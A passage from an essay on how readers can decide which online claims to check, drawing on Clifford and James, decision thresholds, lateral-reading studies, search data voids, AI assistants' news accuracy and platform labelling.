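The result for video may not last. The study appeared in early 2024, before anyone could cheaply make convincing video with AI, and people who have since been fooled by a few such clips may be more willing to accept the excuse. The experiments also measured reactions to a single denial in a survey, whereas journalists and opponents would challenge a denial made in public.

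A denial should shift a rational listener's view slightly. Suppose that 95 per cent of innocent politicians and 80 per cent of guilty ones would call a damaging report fake. A listener who was 80 per cent sure of a politician's guilt should be about 77 per cent sure after hearing the denial. If the listener's confidence falls much further than that, the politician is benefiting from the listener's general suspicion that anything might be fake.

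A reader who follows zero-trust reasoning strictly lets liars benefit fully from distrust of real evidence. A guilty politician wouldn't even need to call a leaked recording fake, because the reader would reject it as long as the politician refused to hand over the original file.

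## Choosing what to check and what to ignore

A reader who spent five minutes checking each of the forty comments under the high-street article would need three hours and twenty minutes. Nobody can verify everything, so readers need a workable way to decide which claims to check, which to accept for now and which to ignore. Strict zero-trust reasoning doesn't help them decide, because it gives no weight to any unchecked claim, whether the claim is about the library ramp or a medicine.

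### Clifford and James

The English mathematician William Clifford made the best-known argument for a strict rule in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagines a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship, sends it to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. In a second story, closer to comment sections, islanders publicly accuse members of a religious minority of stealing children. A commission finds the accused innocent, and the accusers could easily have found the same evidence if they had looked.

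Clifford concluded that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He wrote that someone who is too busy to study a question "should have no time to believe".

His rule is milder than it sounds. Clifford lets us believe someone when we have reasonable grounds to think they know the subject and are telling the truth about it. So he would let the reader take the council engineers' word for the ambulance figure. He also thought we often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, partly because acting produces more evidence.

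The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that Clifford had treated two aims as one: believing truths and avoiding errors. A person can do well at one by giving up on the other, as somebody who believes nothing never makes a mistake but never learns anything. James compared Clifford to a general who tells soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

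James still accepted waiting for evidence when little depends on the answer or the decision can be put off. He objected to waiting when a person has to choose now and the choice matters, because waiting could then mean missing a truth.

In *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism*, Magnus (2020) finds an argument in James's essay that applies to every comment. Any belief that goes beyond the evidence risks error, and evidence alone can't settle how much risk to accept. This argument is separate from the examples that readers of James often concentrate on, in which a belief helps to make itself true, such as a climber's confidence before a dangerous leap. Those examples don't apply to the high street, since believing that takings fell doesn't make them fall.

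*Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) assigns numbers to the two aims of believing truths and avoiding errors. Let R be the value of being right about a claim and W the badness of being wrong, with W larger than R and suspended judgement worth nothing. On average, believing the claim is then better than suspending judgement only if its probability is above W / (W + R), and disbelieving it is better only if its probability is below R / (W + R). Between those thresholds, suspending judgement is best. If being wrong is twice as bad as being right is good, the thresholds are two-thirds and one-third. If it is 99 times as bad, the reader should suspend judgement on everything between 1 and 99 per cent, which is roughly how a follower of zero-trust reasoning behaves.

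### The probability at which to act

Often the reader only has to decide what to do. Let *a* be the cost of acting on a claim that turns out to be false, and *b* the cost of ignoring one that turns out to be true. If the claim has probability p, acting on it costs (1 − p)a on average and ignoring it costs pb. The two are equal when:

p = a / (a + b)

Above that probability, it is better to act. Doctors have used this rule since the 1970s to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

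Suppose a commenter recommends a new restaurant. Following a bad tip leads to one disappointing dinner, which can count as a loss of 1. Ignoring a good tip means missing a place the reader might have gone back to, so that loss could be 2. The threshold for going is then 1 / (1 + 2), or 33 per cent. A reader who starts with a 30 per cent chance that the restaurant is good should stay away. But a comment with a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, the figure worked out earlier for a thread in which half the comments are planted, raises that chance to 36 per cent, so the reader should go.

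Another commenter writes that beetroot juice works as well as blood-pressure tablets, so people can stop taking the tablets. Acting on this claim if it is false could lead to a stroke, while ignoring it if it is true means taking some unnecessary tablets. If the first mistake is 200 times as bad as the second, the threshold for acting on the claim is a 99.5 per cent probability that it is true.

Medical claims don't always need strong evidence, though. Suppose a third commenter writes that the maker has recalled a batch of baby formula. A parent who wrongly believes this wastes the price of a tin, but one who wrongly ignores it may make a child ill. Reversing the earlier weights for the two errors gives a threshold for acting of 0.5 per cent, so the parent should put the tin aside even if they think the comment is probably false.

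A reader can also check a claim before acting on it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a quick search confirms 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones. A confirmation then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9, and a failure to confirm divides them by 9. Using the invented costs above, the table shows when the search could change the decision.

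| Claim | Cost of wrongly acting | Cost of wrongly ignoring | Act above | A quick search can change the decision between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new restaurant is good | 1 | 2 | 33% | 5% and 82% |
| Juice can replace the tablets | 200 | 1 | 99.5% | 96% and 99.9% |
| The formula has been recalled | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.06% and 4% |

For the restaurant, a search is useful if it is quick and the reader isn't already fairly sure. At a probability of 33 per cent, it saves on average about half the cost of a disappointing dinner, so ten minutes of reading reviews may be worthwhile and an hour probably isn't.

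The result for the tablets is less obvious. A reader who gives the juice claim a 5 per cent chance, searches, and finds a page that confirms it should rise to about 32 per cent, which is nowhere near enough. An evening of such searches is wasted unless it turns up something far more reliable. The reader should ask a doctor or forget about it. With the formula, a parent who starts above 4 per cent should put the tin aside even if a quick search finds nothing, because one true recall in ten would escape the search. (Comparing the batch number with the maker's recall notice is a much better check and takes a minute.)

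Estimates of how bad each mistake would be are guesses, and people will disagree about them. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the probability instead. If a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, the odds against it are 4 to 1, so a reader only has to decide whether wrongly ignoring it would be more than four times as bad as wrongly acting on it. Their own example is a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6 per cent chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be more than about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues judge that it wouldn't be, and recommend waiting.

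Professionals often don't follow the rule. For one form of tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report calculated treatment thresholds of about 2 to 3 per cent, while most doctors say they wouldn't treat a patient whose probability of having the disease was below 20 to 50 per cent. This may be because doctors feel worse about harm from a treatment they gave than about harm from a disease they left untreated. The calculations may also leave out things that doctors are right to consider. Readers may have a similar bias if they find it more embarrassing to believe a fake than to miss a true warning. James accused Clifford of much the same "private horror of becoming a dupe".

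### Leaving the page

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had broken away over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable, compared with half of the historians and a fifth of the students.

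The historians and students mostly stayed on each site to study it, and official-looking logos and domain names misled many of them. The fact-checkers looked at each site briefly, then opened new tabs and searched for what others said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better answers in a fraction of the time, because whoever runs a site controls its appearance but has much less control over what others write about it. Many courses have taught the opposite. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts lateral reading with checklists such as the CRAAP test, which has students judge a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, and so keeps them reading the page they doubt.

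People can learn the technique fairly quickly. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, added lessons on it to an online nutrition course. Before the lessons, 3 of 87 students left a site to find out about it, and afterwards 67 did so at least once. These counts can't separate the effect of the lessons from practice at the test. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, compared 271 high-school students in one city, whose teachers gave them six one-hour lessons over three months, with 228 students in ordinary classes. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. In *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies*, college civics students taught the technique read laterally more often and judged sources better than students who took the usual course with the same teachers.

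All these students knew they were being tested, and a student who can judge a site in class may not bother at home. Lateral reading also needs a source with a reputation. It works well on a website that a commenter links to, but searching for a day-old account called "Dave" will find nothing.

### Critical ignoring

Lateral reading saves effort partly because it lets people abandon a bad source early. In 2023 Anastasia Kozyreva, Sam Wineburg, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig included lateral reading in a broader skill they called critical ignoring, or deliberately choosing what to ignore to save attention for better things. They also recommend self-nudging, such as removing a distracting app from the phone's home screen, and not replying to trolls. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020), an earlier paper that Kozyreva co-wrote, compares good online habits to washing one's hands.

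Ignoring a claim is different from disbelieving it. A reader who scrolls past "takings fell by a third" should be exactly as confident in the claim afterwards as before. Zero-trust reasoning also leaves the belief unchanged, but someone who ignores a comment can accept that it is probably useful evidence, decide that finding out how useful isn't worth the time, and return to it if the question starts to matter.

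Under this policy, a reader who ignores whatever they find annoying will mostly ignore opponents, which is a form of selective scepticism. Readers should therefore choose what to ignore for reasons other than its conclusion, such as whether the subject matters to them or whether the commenter offers anything to check. It also works better to skip a comment than to read it and then dismiss it. People tend to find a statement more believable once they have seen it several times, and deciding to disregard the repetition may not undo this.

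### When searching backfires

Campaigns against misinformation often tell people to look up suspicious stories. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They sent Americans popular news articles, mostly within two or three days of publication, and had six professional fact-checkers rate the same articles.

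In the first experiment, researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half of 3,006 people to search online before judging articles. This raised the share of ratings that called a false or misleading article true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30 per cent. In each of the next three experiments, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again, and belief in false articles rose by about 7 points. Belief rose even for articles that were three to six months old, when fact-checks had had time to appear. In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of people who had called a false article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had believed it changed to "false".

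In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google searches and the results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. People whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites were more likely to believe the article than people who hadn't searched, while those who saw only very reliable sites were not. Aslett and colleagues didn't assign the results at random, so the people who got unreliable results may have differed in other ways. For example, people with weaker digital skills got more unreliable results.

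The likely explanation is what researchers call a data void, a topic or phrase on which a search engine has little reliable material. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that used "famine" without "engineered" never returned an unreliable site in the top ten results, but 63 per cent of those with "engineered famine" did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it mainly finds people who believe the story. The unreliable sites copy from each other, so a reader who finds four of them may mistake one source for four.

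Pasting in the headline or web address had a similar effect. Of these searches, 77 per cent returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. But they made up only about 9 per cent of all searches, so they account for roughly a quarter of those that returned an unreliable site. Most of the rest came from people who had chosen their own words.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. It seems to have made them more willing to believe articles, true or false, whereas general warnings about misinformation had the opposite effect. On the figures from the first experiment, searching improves accuracy if more than about 44 per cent of the articles people look up are true. In the second, where belief in true articles rose by only 2.1 points, more than 77 per cent would have to be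 true. People who search only when they are suspicious probably look up a smaller share of true articles than that.

These results don't contradict the trials of lateral reading. Aslett and colleagues encouraged people to search for information about an article, while the lessons in the trials taught students to find out who was behind a source. The students also had hours of practice. A reader who wants to check the ambulance figure should therefore search for the council's study by name, because a search for "ambulance death trap high street" will probably find the leaflet that started the rumour.

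### "Do your own research"

Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, connected these findings with the advice to "do your own research", a favourite slogan of conspiracy theorists and some media-literacy teachers. Levy argued in 2022 that laypeople who investigate a specialist question are more likely to lose knowledge than gain it, and would do better to accept what the experts say. He thinks such research can help people understand a subject, as long as they don't expect to overturn the expert view.

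Nathan Ballantyne, Jared Celniker and David Dunning have also examined the slogan. A central worry is that beginners often lack the knowledge to notice their own mistakes. In experiments Dunning and Carmen Sanchez published in 2018, people learned to diagnose invented diseases from lists of symptoms. They started cautiously, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy.

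Experts are sometimes wrong, as people often point out, and Magnus describes a good example. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Barry Marshall suspected a bacterium, swallowed some of it, fell ill, and later shared a Nobel Prize. But Marshall was a doctor who already had evidence from patients and could run a test that might have proved him wrong, while someone who reads about ulcers online for an evening has no such training, evidence or test.

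Levy's argument is weaker where laypeople can't tell who the experts are, or where the question doesn't require expertise. Anyone can open the council's study and see whether it gives a figure of four minutes. Judging whether the engineers modelled the traffic correctly does require expertise, and a reader who tries it alone will probably end up overconfident.

### Asking an AI assistant

Many readers now ask a chatbot instead of searching. In an experiment published in late 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with a verdict from ChatGPT. The model identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

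That model was GPT-3.5, which current models far surpass, so its error rate is weak evidence about today's assistants. How people respond to the verdicts may have changed less. An "unsure" verdict should leave a reader's belief roughly unchanged, but many of these readers took it as mild support.

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger test of the assistants themselves. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, and serious problems with sources, such as a missing or incorrect attribution, in 31 per cent. The test used free versions from mid-2025, and a flaw in an answer doesn't always make its conclusion wrong. But bad attributions prevent someone who is checking a claim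 from going to the original source.

An AI assistant that searches the web can fall into the same data voids as a person, and if two assistants draw on the same pages, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The safest way to use an assistant is to ask where a figure comes from and then open the document.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* raises a deeper problem for companies that want AI to filter out misinformation, which is again the regress of verification. Designers need to know which claims are false to tell whether the system picks them out reliably, but they need a reliable way of picking out false claims to know which ones are false. Checking the system's verdicts against later events helps with forecasts about roadworks, but a good record on roadworks may be weak evidence of accuracy on disputed political claims, which are the ones people most want such a system to judge.

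### What labels can't establish

Platforms can save readers some checking by labelling accounts and files, but readers easily assume a label proves more than it does. Twitter's blue tick once meant that the company had confirmed who ran an account, which did not show that the account's posts were true. In November 2022 Twitter began selling the tick, and an impostor with one posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, as Twitter is now called, €120 million, partly because anyone could pay for "verified" status without the company meaningfully checking who they were.

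A more basic problem is that the provenance records attached to pictures and videos often don't reach viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence that a picture or video is fake. If 5 per cent of genuine photographs carried a record and no fakes did, a reader who was 50 per cent sure a photograph was genuine should drop only to about 49 per cent on finding no record.

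### Training readers or changing platforms

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask readers to check claims, since checking takes effort and often goes wrong. Pavličić Cerović and Nedeljković (2025), in *It’s not just the Web, It’s the Spider as well*, call these philosophers structuralists and disagree with them. Boyd Millar, one of the structuralists, argues that the internet exploits weaknesses that everyone has, such as believing what they hear repeatedly, and that education would achieve too little to justify its cost. Tanya de Villiers-Botha holds that people who pick up false beliefs from Google are mostly not to blame, because they can't see how it ranks its results. Regina Rini thinks it is reasonable for individuals to trust people who share their politics, and proposes that platforms display a reputation score for each user.

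Pavličić Cerović and Nedeljković accept that no user can trace every claim, but doubt that anyone else can do it for them. Professional fact-checkers can't keep up, they often disagree about ambiguous statements, and if they rely on official sources they may silence people whose views are merely unusual. Software has trouble with true but misleading statements, such as the claim that a politician "increased the deficit" in a year when any government would have borrowed to help people pay for energy. Pavličić Cerović and Nedeljković would rather teach people how their own habits, including what they share, affect what they and others believe.

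These objections show that fact-checking can't cover everything, but they don't show that it fails. In the experiments by Hoes and colleagues, fact-checks were the only kind of post that improved discernment. Pavličić Cerović and Nedeljković also don't test their own proposal. The lateral-reading trials are better evidence for education, and they count against Millar's pessimism, although giving every adult six lessons isn't feasible. *Citizens Versus the Internet* acknowledges that formal teaching is slow and unlikely to reach older people, and offers simple decision aids to supplement it.

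Changes to a platform reach all its users at once. On X, volunteers can write notes that correct misleading posts, and the platform displays the notes that users with differing views rate as helpful. Researchers led by the University of Washington reported in 2025 that reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller because most notes appeared after the post had spread.

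The two remedies suit different problems. Readers, however well trained, mostly can't see data voids or groups of accounts run by one person, while platforms and search engines have the data to deal with them. But how likely a claim must be before someone should act on it depends on how bad a mistake would be for that person, and a platform doesn't know who has a tin of the recalled formula at home.
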